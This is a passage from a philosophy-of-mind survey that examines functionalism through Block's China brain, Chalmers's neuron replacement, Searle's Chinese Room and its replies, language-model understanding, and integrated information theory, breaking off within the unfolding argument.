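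The same grouping works for Block's conversation machine. Its place in the tree records everything said so far. If Aunt Bertha has a machine table, we can label each place in the tree with the state that the same conversation would have put her in. The labels then change as her table specifies until the hour ends. Putnam saw that if any grouping of physical conditions counts as a state, functionalism collapses into behaviourism for systems with the right inputs and outputs.

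David Chalmers answered by adding the requirement that a computational state be a combination of smaller states, each belonging to a separate physical component. What each component does next must depend in the right way on the others, for every combination of states they could be in. The carrying adder, for example, has a part that holds the carry. If we change that part while the device is adding 4 and 8, it will write 3 instead of 2. The table adder gives the same sums, and we could group its entries by whether they involve a carry, but it has no part that we could set to "carry" while leaving the digits alone.

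Chalmers's condition is a good answer to Putnam and Searle, since a rock has no components that depend on each other the way a word processor's do. It also requires functionalists to say which components a mind needs, because a list of states with the right transitions no longer suffices.

### The conversation machine again

Most functionalists deny that Block's machine has a mind, but how firmly they can deny it depends on their version of functionalism. Psychofunctionalists have the easiest case, because nothing in the machine resembles human memory or sentence processing. Machine functionalists need something like Chalmers's condition to exclude it. Commonsense functionalism is harder to apply, because the platitudes it relies on mention beliefs and desires without describing any mechanism.

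David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that the machine's later states don't depend on its earlier ones in the right way. What happens to people on Monday and what they think about it afterwards change how they will respond on Tuesday. The machine's entries are fixed in advance, and only its place among them changes.

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar disputes this. He describes a robot like Block's, except that its table is divided into spreadsheets. For each possible input, a sheet gives both a response and the number of the sheet to open next. He points out that the sheet in use depends on all earlier inputs, so later responses do depend on earlier states. He also argues that it can't matter that somebody wrote all the responses down beforehand, since he would still have a mind if a demon had recorded every possible response of his brain before he was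 born.

He is right that the machine's past affects its future, but it does so only through one item, the number of the open sheet. A person can forget the name of Aunt Bertha's husband and keep nearly everything else they know, but no single part of the machine holds that belief. If the platitudes about belief require states that can come and go separately and combine with one another, the machine has no beliefs.

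Pelczar argues that when someone infers from a rooster's crowing that the sun is about to rise, the new belief has to depend on earlier ones, and that states defined by the brain's inputs and outputs can depend on each other in the same way. He calls his position a form of input-output functionalism and counts Lewis as an earlier supporter. That reading of Lewis is contestable, since Lewis's definitions explicitly mention relations among mental states.

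In his main positive argument, Pelczar claims that our beliefs and other cognitive features are the immediate causes of the behaviour we take as evidence of them. He holds that the immediate causes of that behaviour are the brain's input-output features, and concludes that the cognitive features are the same as these. He also argues that natural selection favoured brains for what they made bodies do, regardless of their internal wiring. But a belief that it is raining does not usually move anyone's arm by itself. It combines with a wish to stay dry to produce an intention to pick up an umbrella, so it looks like one of the internal states that his argument leaves out. Pelczar acknowledges that an opponent could locate beliefs among those internal states, but thinks that none has given a good reason to.

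On the more common view, two systems that behave alike can still differ mentally, unless they also have the same relevant functional organisation. Functionalists have to make an exception for states that depend partly on the outside world or the past. Block's example is a newly made cell-for-cell duplicate of you, which cannot remember your bar mitzvah because it never had one. Theorists who think consciousness requires physical feedback or integrated information would make further exceptions.

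### A nation that imitates a brain

Block's best-known objection is that a system could have the right organisation and no mind. He imagines a body like yours with a group of little men in its head instead of a brain. Lights show the incoming nerve signals, buttons send the outgoing ones, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man carries out one entry in your machine table. For instance, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Block then replaces the men with a billion people in China, connects them to the body by two-way radio, and displays the current state on satellites. He supposes that this system is functionally equivalent to you for an hour.

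Block argues that an hour is long enough for the nation to have your organisation, even though that organisation includes how you would react to a week of reading the *Reader's Digest*. He reasons that organisation depends on what a system would do from each of its states, and those conditionals can be true for an hour. He also thinks the nation's slowness does not matter, because we might meet intelligent beings who looked almost motionless to us and whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography.

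Block doubts that the nation has mental states, and especially that it has qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the hurting of a pain. Putnam, thinking of swarms of bees, had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that each have the relevant organisation. Block replies by imagining people far smaller than electrons, who fly spaceships that imitate our elementary particles. If you lived for some years among the "oxygen" and "carbon" these ships form, your body would come to consist mostly of spaceships. You would surely still feel pain, so a thing can have a mind even if some of its parts have minds too.

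Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that the nation would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people. Numbers this large arise easily because a table needs an entry for every combination of state and input. A system with 100 million parts, each either on or off, has more than that many total states. The conversation machine's table grows very quickly in a similar way, and functionalists can use this resemblance in reply. Block's nation has one state at a time, posted on a card, so a functionalist who follows Chalmers can deny that it shares the organisation of a brain. Block says that his simulation need not fit the psychological or neurophysiological theories that are true of people.

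This reply fails against another version, in which each person plays the part of a single neuron. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a system in which people call everyone on their list when their phone rings, and the pattern of calls copies the pattern of firing in a brain. The system needs only as many people as the brain has neurons, and it preserves the brain's parts and their relations. According to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, almost every kind of functionalism is false if people are right to feel that such a system has no mind like ours.

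It is hard to know how much weight to give that feeling. David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious, and thought they would find it just as implausible that together they produced someone who understood English. Block grants that a lump of grey tissue is no more plausible as a seat of experience than a crowd of little men, but replies that we know from our own case that brains have experiences, and we have no such knowledge of the nation. Its designers built it to mimic our winces, so its winces are not good evidence of pain. This gives us a reason not to assume the nation has experiences, which is weaker than a reason to think it has none.

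The argument is also weaker for understanding than for pain. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. None of them understood the sentence, but that leaves open whether the whole arrangement did. Searle raises the same question in his Chinese Room thought experiment, with one man instead of a crowd.

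### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that the right functional organisation is enough for conscious experience. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. Your organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout. If the final silicon brain has no experiences, your experiences must have either stopped suddenly or faded. It would be strange if replacing one neuron among billions suddenly ended them. But if they faded, there would be a stage at which you insisted that a tomato looked bright red when you could barely experience colour, although nothing was wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that your experience would survive.

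In a companion argument, Chalmers imagines a switch that connects the rest of your brain either to your own visual cortex or to a silicon copy with the same internal causal structure. If the copy produced different colour experiences, flipping the switch would change your experience dramatically, yet you would never notice. Chalmers holds that the laws of nature connect experience to functional organisation, so systems in our world with the same organisation have the same experiences. He does not conclude that experience is itself functional organisation.

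When Chalmers replaces a brain's neurons with silicon chips, each chip keeps its neuron's place among the others. McDermott's rewriting of a program into a table instead removes some of the program's internal relations in each round. A functionalist can therefore accept that the silicon brain has a mind and deny that the table does.

Pelczar tries to close this gap by replacing the visual cortex with spreadsheets that give the rest of the brain exactly the signals it expects. Again the person notices nothing when the switch is flipped, and Pelczar concludes that the spreadsheets would support the same visual experience. His argument assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same because the brain's inputs and outputs do. A functionalist like Chalmers can reply that what someone believes about their experience may depend partly on the structure of the visual cortex. But someone who thinks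 biology matters can say the same about the silicon copy, and Pelczar expects Block to do so. The replacement arguments give good reason to think that experience would not change without a change in beliefs about it. They do not establish what those beliefs depend on, so they cannot settle how much organisation has to match.

### Is there a right level of detail?

Block calls a theory of mind liberal if it is so coarse that it attributes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it is so fine that it denies minds to things that have them. He argues that no version of functionalism avoids both problems.

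Small differences in behaviour cause trouble for functionalism. Suppose you say "darn" when you stub your toe and someone else says "damn". If the theory includes every mentally significant response, your pains count as different states because they have different effects. The same then applies to your desire to avoid pain, to the beliefs that interact with that desire, and so on until the two of you share almost no mental states. Block and Jerry Fodor concluded that functionalists need a way to pick out a state without using the whole theory.

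Adding detail to a functionalist theory creates the opposite problem, because the theory then excludes creatures that have minds. William Lycan suggested including much of human physiology, which would exclude Block's nation but also intelligent Martians. A theory at the level of single neurons would exclude any creature that had the same thoughts as us but slightly different wiring, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson regard that level as absurdly fine. A theory that mentions feet when it describes outputs excludes creatures whose limbs end in wheels. But if we describe inputs and outputs only by their roles, the economy of Bolivia might count as having a mind when a rich eccentric manipulates it.

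The right level of description may differ from one mental state to another. Feeling pain might require a good deal of human physiology. Understanding why we carry in addition seems to require something more abstract, perhaps states that represent tens and units and can combine with other things the person knows. We would then choose the level for each state by asking which internal differences affect it. That is less arbitrary than picking a level in advance, but it requires an account of each state, and philosophers don't agree on one for understanding.

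The same difficulty affects recent arguments about language models. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses Lewis's view to argue that some of these systems think. She says that critics who call them mere text predictors confuse the goal of their training with the mechanism that achieves it. If the best way to predict text is to build an internal model of how things in the world cause each other, a system that does so may have states with the same causal roles as human concepts. She claims a match only for concepts, and expects human feelings and goals to depend on human physiology.

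Sekatskaya cites research which, in her reading, finds internal states that play the same causal roles in producing a model's answers as human concepts play in us. This is the right kind of evidence for a functionalist, since it concerns what happens between input and output. She also notes that most people credit these systems with knowledge and planning, which is much weaker evidence because people can base such judgements on conversation alone. She reports that functionalists do not agree on how fine-grained the similarity must be before we can infer conscious experience, and she leaves that question open. She also grants that researchers need to do more work to find out how similar these systems are to human thought.

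Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that existing language models are cognitive agents similar to people. Pelczar observes that they don't specify which of a model's properties are cognitive, so a behaviourist could accept their position too. Pelczar's own standard is unusually generous, but he still thinks we can't yet judge whether current models meet it.

Lewis allowed for mistakes in a theory, so a state can count as a belief if it comes near enough to fitting the whole cluster of platitudes about belief. A language model may satisfy some of these platitudes and fail others. For example, it might draw a conclusion from two things it has read, yet lack the links that people have between seeing rain, believing that it is raining and reaching for an umbrella. Lewis admitted that nearness is hard to analyse, so two functionalists could agree about every state inside a model and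 still disagree about whether any of them is a belief.

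## Searle's Chinese Room and the replies to it

Functionalists agree that the right organisation would be enough for a mind, though they disagree about which organisation that is. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that no organisation specified by a computer program could be enough for understanding. He reasoned that a person could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word of Chinese.

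### The man in the room

Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains human understanding. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, most say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

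Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for which characters to hand back when he sees certain others. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the first batch is a script, the second is a story and the third is a list of questions, and the characters he hands back are answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. The two sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones.

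According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing had already described a person doing a computer's work in 1948. His "paper machine" was a chess program in ordinary language that someone could carry out by hand without knowing that the symbols stood for chess moves.

Searle's claim is stronger than the one Block makes about his conversation machine, since Block allows that a computer with a richer program might think. Searle argues that the man could follow any program anyone proposed, including one that keeps notes and revises them. He writes that it is "not the point at all" that machines can produce the same answers by different methods.

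*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker might ask the room for the sum of any two numbers, so the rulebook has to work for arbitrary numbers. A short list of stored answers would not be enough. The rulebook could include the carrying adder's 200 entries, written in Chinese numerals. When someone asks for 47 plus 85, the man matches shapes, copies out the numeral for 2, makes a mark for the carry, and ends up with the numerals for 132. He doesn't know that he has added anything, but a Chinese bookkeeper who goes through the same steps does. If Searle is right, two systems can have the same behaviour and the same algorithm but differ in what they understand.

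### The narrow argument and the wider one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument about the room roughly as follows.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The first premise doesn't specify which program would be enough, so the second has to hold for every program. Searle can't try them all, but he thinks he doesn't need to, because a person can follow rules about shapes without knowing what the shapes mean.

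In 1984 he gave a wider argument, which doesn't mention Chinese.

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic: they specify operations on symbols by their shapes.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics: a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The room supports the third premise of this wider argument. That premise also has some independent appeal, because logicians can write all the rules for manipulating a set of symbols before anyone decides what the symbols stand for. Most of the replies address the narrow argument, though they disagree about where it goes wrong.

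### Who is supposed to understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese characters, and it is the whole system that understands. This casts doubt on the second premise, since the man alone doesn't run the program, just as a computer's processor doesn't run one without its memory. Strong AI's supporters had not been clear about what was supposed to do the understanding. The title of a 1978 paper by Schank credited his group's computer with understanding, but the text credited the program.

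Searle finds it hard to believe that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't. His main answer, though, is to imagine that the man memorises the rules and the characters, does every step in his head, and walks out of the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of the man.

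The last step assumes that if a person can't do something, no part of the person can. Jack Copeland replies that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most people who can catch have never heard of a tensor. The original example can lead to the reverse mistake of supposing that a whole can't understand Chinese if one of its parts doesn't. You understand English, although none of the neurons in your brain does.

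David Cole and Block also deny that memorising the program would turn the man into the system. They think the result would be more like multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. If so, we can infer nothing about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance. John Haugeland says Searle asks what it would be like to consciously implement another mind, then looks for that mind's understanding in the implementer.

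Ordinary computers show how an implementer can differ from what it implements. A laptop that can add 347 and 285 can also run a program that imitates a carrying adder with only two columns, which is too few for that sum. The program can also have a rule that the laptop lacks. A game may forbid moving backwards, for example, but that rule doesn't apply to anything else the laptop does.

Searle considers the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language, and argues that they are completely different. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He says that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it has the right program and gives the right answers, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. He is right that the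 systems reply doesn't show that the room understands Chinese. But he set out to prove that the room doesn't understand Chinese, so he needs to rule out the possibility his critics describe.

Searle also argues that the systems reply makes understanding far too common. We can describe a stomach as taking in information, processing it and putting out more, so the stomach would have to understand something too. A functionalist can answer this with Chalmers's requirement that a system's components depend on each other in the right way. Calling a stomach's contents "information" doesn't give the stomach the organisation of a Chinese speaker.

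In 1991 Jerry Fodor offered a different reason for rejecting the second premise. He argued that each symbol in a running program must directly cause the next, so a room with a man between the symbols isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Fodor's argument also has the awkward consequence that nobody has ever run a program on Turing's paper machine, in which a person carries out the steps by hand.

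### The Chinese and Korean answerers

In 1980, Marvin Minsky and others suggested in the virtual mind reply that a running program might create an agent distinct from both the operator and the whole room, as a video game character is distinct from the console. On this view, the narrow argument's first premise misstates what supporters of AI need to claim. They need only hold that running the right program creates understanding, not that whatever runs the program understands.

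Cole develops this reply by considering what else the room might be asked. Schank's program could answer a few questions about what happened to someone in a restaurant, but a program that could pass a demanding Turing test would also have to answer Chinese questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or his breakfast. His memories and opinions don't affect them, and the only trait of his that matters is his industriousness. So if anyone means these answers, it is someone other than Searle.

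Cole then imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express a different set of memories and beliefs, and include a denial of knowing any of the other language. If there is a mind behind each set of answers, there must be two minds, since the same mind can't both know Korean and not know it. Two minds can't both be identical with the one man who runs the program, or with the one computer. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

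However, the only evidence for two minds is the content of the answers, and a ventriloquist can give two dummies incompatible life stories without creating two new minds. Cole's example therefore shows how to count the minds if the program creates any, but not whether it creates any. It still damages the narrow argument, whose evidence was that Searle himself would understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered this point.

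The physicist Roger Penrose defends Searle by imagining a room as big as India, with the Indian people carrying out the program. He finds it very implausible that their work could produce an understanding that makes no difference to the consciousness of any of them. But Roger Sperry's experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated suggest that one brain may support two centres of consciousness. So the idea of a second mind that the first knows nothing about isn't absurd in itself, although the experiments provide little evidence about whether a memorised rulebook could support one.

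### Copying the brain

Supporters of the brain simulator reply can agree that Schank's program understands nothing. They propose a better one that copies the sequence of neuron firings in a native speaker's brain as she reads a Chinese story and answers questions about it. They hold that the second premise is false for this program. If the machine does everything her neurons do, it seems arbitrary to deny it the understanding we grant her.

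Searle first says that this reply is strange coming from a supporter of strong AI, since strong AI was supposed to let us learn how the mind works without learning how the brain does. He then replaces the rulebook and paper with a huge network of water pipes that has one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The man turns the valves, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the network copies the formal pattern of the neuron firings but not the causal properties that enable the brain to produce understanding.

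The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Searle is now relying on a different kind of evidence. In the original room he could appeal to his own failure to understand. He can't check from the inside whether the water pipes understand, so he relies on the feeling that plumbing doesn't think. Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill. He wrote that we would find parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. But if we walked through an enlarged brain, we would see only cells releasing chemicals, which wouldn't seem to explain a perception either.

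The encyclopedia also describes a variant in which surgeons replace the brain of a patient, Otto, neuron by neuron. Searle, in his room, controls each artificial neuron by radio, following rules without knowing what the signals are for. Otto behaves exactly as before. When Searle controls a single neuron, nobody would take his ignorance of Otto's thoughts as evidence that Otto has none. It is hard to see why his ignorance should become good evidence when he controls a million neurons, or all of them, so someone who thinks that Otto eventually stops understanding needs another argument.

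Paul and Patricia Churchland accept that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but attribute this to its method. They think brains are networks that transform patterns of activity without following rules for symbols, and that a machine of that kind might understand. Searle would object to such a machine as he did to the water pipes if it worked by running a program.

### Behaviour and intuition

We know that other people understand Chinese only from what they say and do, so according to the other minds reply, we should also credit a computer that does equally well with understanding. Searle answers that his question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thinks it can't be just a program and its output, because these can exist without understanding. His distinction is a good one, and it also limits Turing's polite convention. But his evidence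 that a program and its output can exist without understanding is the Chinese Room, so this answer is no stronger than the original argument.

Searle is less dismissive of behaviour than this exchange suggests. He says that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute thoughts to it as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program explained everything it did.

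If programs can match all our behaviour without understanding, it is also unclear why understanding evolved. Natural selection favours animals for what they do, so an animal that understood would have no advantage over one that behaved the same way but only processed information. This difficulty is real but not decisive, because understanding might be a by-product of the particular way nerve cells produce clever behaviour, much as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood.

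Block wrote in his 1980 commentary that Searle's argument depends on intuitions that certain things don't think, and that we may have to give up such intuitions. Larry Hauser also questions the intuition about the man in the room. Searle, who imagines himself as that man, says it is quite obvious that he doesn't understand the Chinese stories. Hauser replies that this might seem true to Searle and still be false, since someone could understand a language without being aware of it.

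This is the least convincing way to attack the second premise, because the evidence that the man doesn't understand Chinese goes beyond his own feeling that he doesn't. He can't tell us in English what the last story was about, and he won't run if someone shouts "fire" at him in Chinese. We would ordinarily take this as strong evidence that a person doesn't understand a language, whatever he thinks of his own abilities. But it is evidence about the man, and defenders of the systems reply already concede that he doesn't understand.

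Our intuitions about the room as a whole may be less reliable, partly because the room is so slow. Daniel Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work things out in time to act on them will not survive. Maudlin disagrees, as Block did about his slow-moving nation, because meeting much faster aliens wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages. Steven Pinker uses slowness to explain why our intuition goes wrong, borrowing an example from the Churchlands. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but it oscillates far too slowly for them to be visible. Pinker thinks that Searle has similarly slowed a mental process until we no longer recognise it. The analogy shows how Searle could be mistaken, but we have independent evidence that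 light is electromagnetic and no comparable evidence that understanding is computation.

Some of the disagreement may be about the word "understand". Schank said in 1978 that by this word he meant only that his program could build a chain of causes representing the events in a story. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English better than French, for example, and French better than German. But he says that the understanding of Schank's computer "is zero", like that of a car or an adding machine. By 2015 Schank was saying that no computer could understand what people told it.

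### Causal powers and simulated rain

Searle explains the difference between himself and a computer by saying that brains have causal powers that programs lack. He compares understanding with lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular biochemical processes. He allows that Martians might understand things with brains made of different stuff, and that people might one day build an artificial brain that understands. He also thinks humans are machines, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends him, stresses that he never denied that a machine could be conscious.

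He denies that a program could supply these powers, because the same program can run on very different materials. Joseph Weizenbaum described how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and Searle thinks these are obviously the wrong kind of stuff to understand anything. A program determines only which formal step follows which. If a computer has any further powers, they come from its materials, and another computer could run the same program without having those powers.

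Searle adds that supporters of strong AI confuse simulating something with duplicating it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, and a simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. He sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Searle's point is persuasive about rain, but it does not apply to every simulation or artificial replacement. An artificial heart really pumps blood, someone with artificial legs can really walk, and a laptop simulating the carrying adder prints real sums. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is a genuine instance of it when being that kind of thing depends only on functional organisation. A simulated storm fails this test because a storm has to contain water. The comparison with rain helps Searle only if understanding depends on something besides organisation, which functionalists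 deny.

Copeland thinks that Searle sometimes relies on an inference equivalent to one he rejects. Searle correctly rejects the inference from "X simulates Y, and Y understands Chinese" to "X understands Chinese". But that is logically equivalent to the inference from "X simulates Y, and X doesn't understand Chinese" to "Y doesn't understand Chinese". According to Copeland, Searle relies on the second inference when he argues that a neural network can't understand Chinese because a man who simulates the network by hand doesn't.

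Chalmers also attacks Searle's wider argument, with a parody about cakes. Recipes are purely syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody fails because it treats a limit of the recipe on paper as a limit of what following it can produce. A running program is likewise a physical process with physical effects. Searle could reply that a recipe specifies ingredients such as flour and butter, whereas a program does not specify its materials. The difference is a fair one, but it returns the argument to whether understanding needs particular materials.

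His positive view doesn't settle that question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says that his original argument rests on two claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics. Functionalists can accept the first. Searle infers that anything else capable of producing a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a trivial consequence. It means only that whatever produces understanding has the power to produce it, and doesn't identify which of the brain's features give it that power.

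Scientists know the reactions by which photosynthesis makes sugar, and they can test a proposed substitute by checking whether it makes sugar too. Searle doesn't identify the corresponding reactions for understanding. He also doesn't accept behaviour as a sufficient test, so it is unclear how anyone could check whether a Martian's brain, or a silicon one, had the right causal powers. Margaret Boden argues that, so far as psychology can tell, the brain's biochemistry matters only for the information it carries. Pinker similarly attributes the brain's causal powers to the pattern of connections between its neurons. If they are right, a computer could have the causal powers that Searle thinks understanding requires.

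In later work Searle connected understanding more closely with consciousness. In 2010 he said the room had shown that running a program isn't sufficient for consciousness or for intentionality, the property of being about something. This is a fuller account of what a computer is supposed to lack, but it doesn't explain why a brain should be conscious when a program with the same organisation is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support the 2010 conclusion.

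### If the systems reply is right

Even if we accept the systems reply, the Chinese Room shows that someone can carry out every step of a program without understanding what the program is about. This refutes strong AI if strong AI is the view that whatever executes the program thereby understands. It also means that we can't find out whether a system understands by examining only the part that executes the program. An engineer who finds nothing in a computer's processor that understands Chinese still doesn't know whether the whole system does.

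But the argument would then not show that two systems running the same program can differ in what they understand. If a native speaker's brain ran the same program as the room, each might contain something that understood Chinese. The man's ignorance of Chinese would not rule this out, just as a native speaker understands Chinese although none of her neurons does.

The bookkeeper who adds 47 and 85 isn't a clear example either. She and the man use the same 200 entries, but she also connects the numerals with prices, counting and the money in the till, while the man has no such connections for Chinese numerals. A functionalist will say that she understands more because her organisation includes more than the adding routine. To show that understanding can vary while organisation stays the same, Searle would have to give the room all of her organisation and then show that nothing in it understood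 arithmetic, which the man's report that he doesn't understand can't do.

### Language models in the room

Schank's programmers wrote his scripts by hand, whereas a language model acquires its abilities by learning to predict text. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, thinks this difference challenges the comparison with the room. His example is a model that has learned from problems about red and blue balls in boxes and then correctly answers one about cyan and purple spheres in containers, though it has probably never encountered those colours in a mathematical problem. He adds that models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. He contrasts this flexibility with the fixed rules that Searle's man follows, but regards it as disputed whether such flexibility amounts to genuine understanding.

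Silver's examples are good evidence that a language model isn't a table of stored conversations, but Searle's argument still applies to it. When a model picks up a task from examples in a conversation, its stored numbers stay the same, and it applies them to a text that now includes the examples. The man in the room could do this too, with enough scratch paper. If a model did 100 billion multiplications per word, one for each stored number, and he did one a second, each word would take him about 3,200 years. At the end he would know no more Chinese than before. Whether anything else in the room would understand Chinese is the same question the systems reply raised about Schank's program.

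Some recent writers use the room to make a different complaint from Searle's. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) connects the room with the claim that a model's knowledge comes from outside and doesn't develop through its own experience. That may be a defect, but Searle allows the man any program, including one that a robot developed over years of experience, and says that he would still understand nothing.

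A model's own statements don't help settle whether it understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when ChatGPT was asked in 2024, it answered that it understood English words, but then answered questions about Searle by saying that it didn't truly understand meaning. The man in the room could have produced either answer in Chinese without knowing which one he had given.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* criticises the main replies to Searle for debating who or what understands without first defining understanding. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which whether a machine understands can depend on the account of understanding we choose. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, separates the question of whether language models understand language from the question of whether this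 gives them an understanding of the world. Searle's example mainly concerns language, because the man does not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means but does know why someone might refuse to pay for a burned hamburger.

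## Same function, different physical causal structure

Searle never identified the causal powers that he thought brains have and computers lack. Some theories of consciousness are more specific. They hold that consciousness depends on causal structure, meaning which physical parts of a system act on which others, and especially on feedback, in which a part's activity affects its own later activity. Two networks can have different causal structures and still give the same outputs. Nobody could build Block's table, but a few logic gates are enough to build two such networks.

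### A loop and a chain

A single unit can do the job of Block's odd-even machine, with 1 as its output for "odd" and 0 for "even". One wire brings it a new digit, 0 or 1, every second. Another wire brings back its own last output, which starts at 0. The unit outputs 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match, which makes it an exclusive-or (XOR) gate. If *xₜ* is the digit that arrives at step *t* and *sₜ* is the output, then

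*sₜ = xₜ XOR sₜ₋₁, with s₀ = 0.*

For the digits 1, 0, 1, the unit outputs 1, 1, 0. The last output is correct because the unit has received two ones, an even number.

We can get the same answers without feedback by using three copies of the gate and passing the result along:

```
     1st digit     2nd digit     3rd digit
         |             |             |
         v             v             v
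0 --> gate A -----> gate B -----> gate C --> answer
```

For the input 1, 0, 1, gates A, B and C output 1, 1 and 0, the same values that the single unit produced one after another. The loop and the chain give the same outputs for all eight sequences of three digits. Engineers call replacing a loop with a chain in this way "unrolling" a network, and philosophers usually call it "unfolding". *Time consciousness* points out that unfolding adds layers in space, so the two kinds of network can reach an output in different ways but give it at the same time.

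The chain has no gate for a fourth digit, so the match holds only for the number of steps its builder chose. But a chain for fifty digits needs only fifty gates, whereas a lookup table would need 2⁵⁰ entries, about a million billion. The chain also keeps the intermediate results, which a table leaves out. Someone who thinks Block's machine is unintelligent because it only looks up replies can't object to the chain on the same grounds.

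The chain does lack a part that affects itself. If we flip the single unit's output halfway through a sequence, the change comes back to that unit a second later. If we flip gate A's output in the chain, gates B and C may change, but nothing comes back to A.

### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its causal structure is irreducible to that of its parts. It measures this irreducibility with a quantity called Φ (phi). A strictly feed-forward system, in which signals travel only one way, has a Φ of zero as a whole. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that such a system generates no more information as a whole than its parts do. In the chain, only outside inputs act on gate A, so we can describe what happens to A without mentioning B or C. If loops connect all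 the parts of a network, we can't separate any of them from the rest in this way.

Tononi and Koch (2015) accept that even complex feed-forward networks are not conscious, and that some very simple systems are. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, say that Φ is greater than zero in every network with feedback. By that standard, even the unit that tracks odd numbers is very slightly conscious. Wiring also affects Φ among networks that all have feedback. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reproduces an example with three systems, each made of three binary units, that compute the same function and have the same overall dynamics but differ in causal structure and in Φ.

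To conclude from IIT that a feed-forward system understands nothing, we need the further premise that understanding requires consciousness, a view Searle came close to in his later work. But a mathematician in dreamless sleep still understands long division, so it would be better to say that understanding requires a capacity for consciousness. According to IIT, the wiring of a strictly feed-forward system rules out that capacity.

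If understanding doesn't require consciousness, Φ has no direct bearing on it. A feed-forward network that could explain why we carry in addition, and apply the explanation to new problems, might understand carrying without experiencing anything. IIT's supporters separate experience from ability. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) calls consciousness a matter of "being" rather than "doing", and anyone who thinks understanding is an ability will count it as doing.

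### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues group IIT with recurrent processing theory, Victor Lamme's view that visual experience begins when later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Both theories have some experimental support. Feedback raises activity in the primary visual cortex when a subject consciously sees a figure, but not under anaesthesia or when another image masks the figure. A practical substitute for Φ is low in coma, intermediate in minimally conscious patients and highest in people who are awake. Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises that no such result can support a theory that identifies consciousness with causal structure.

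1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
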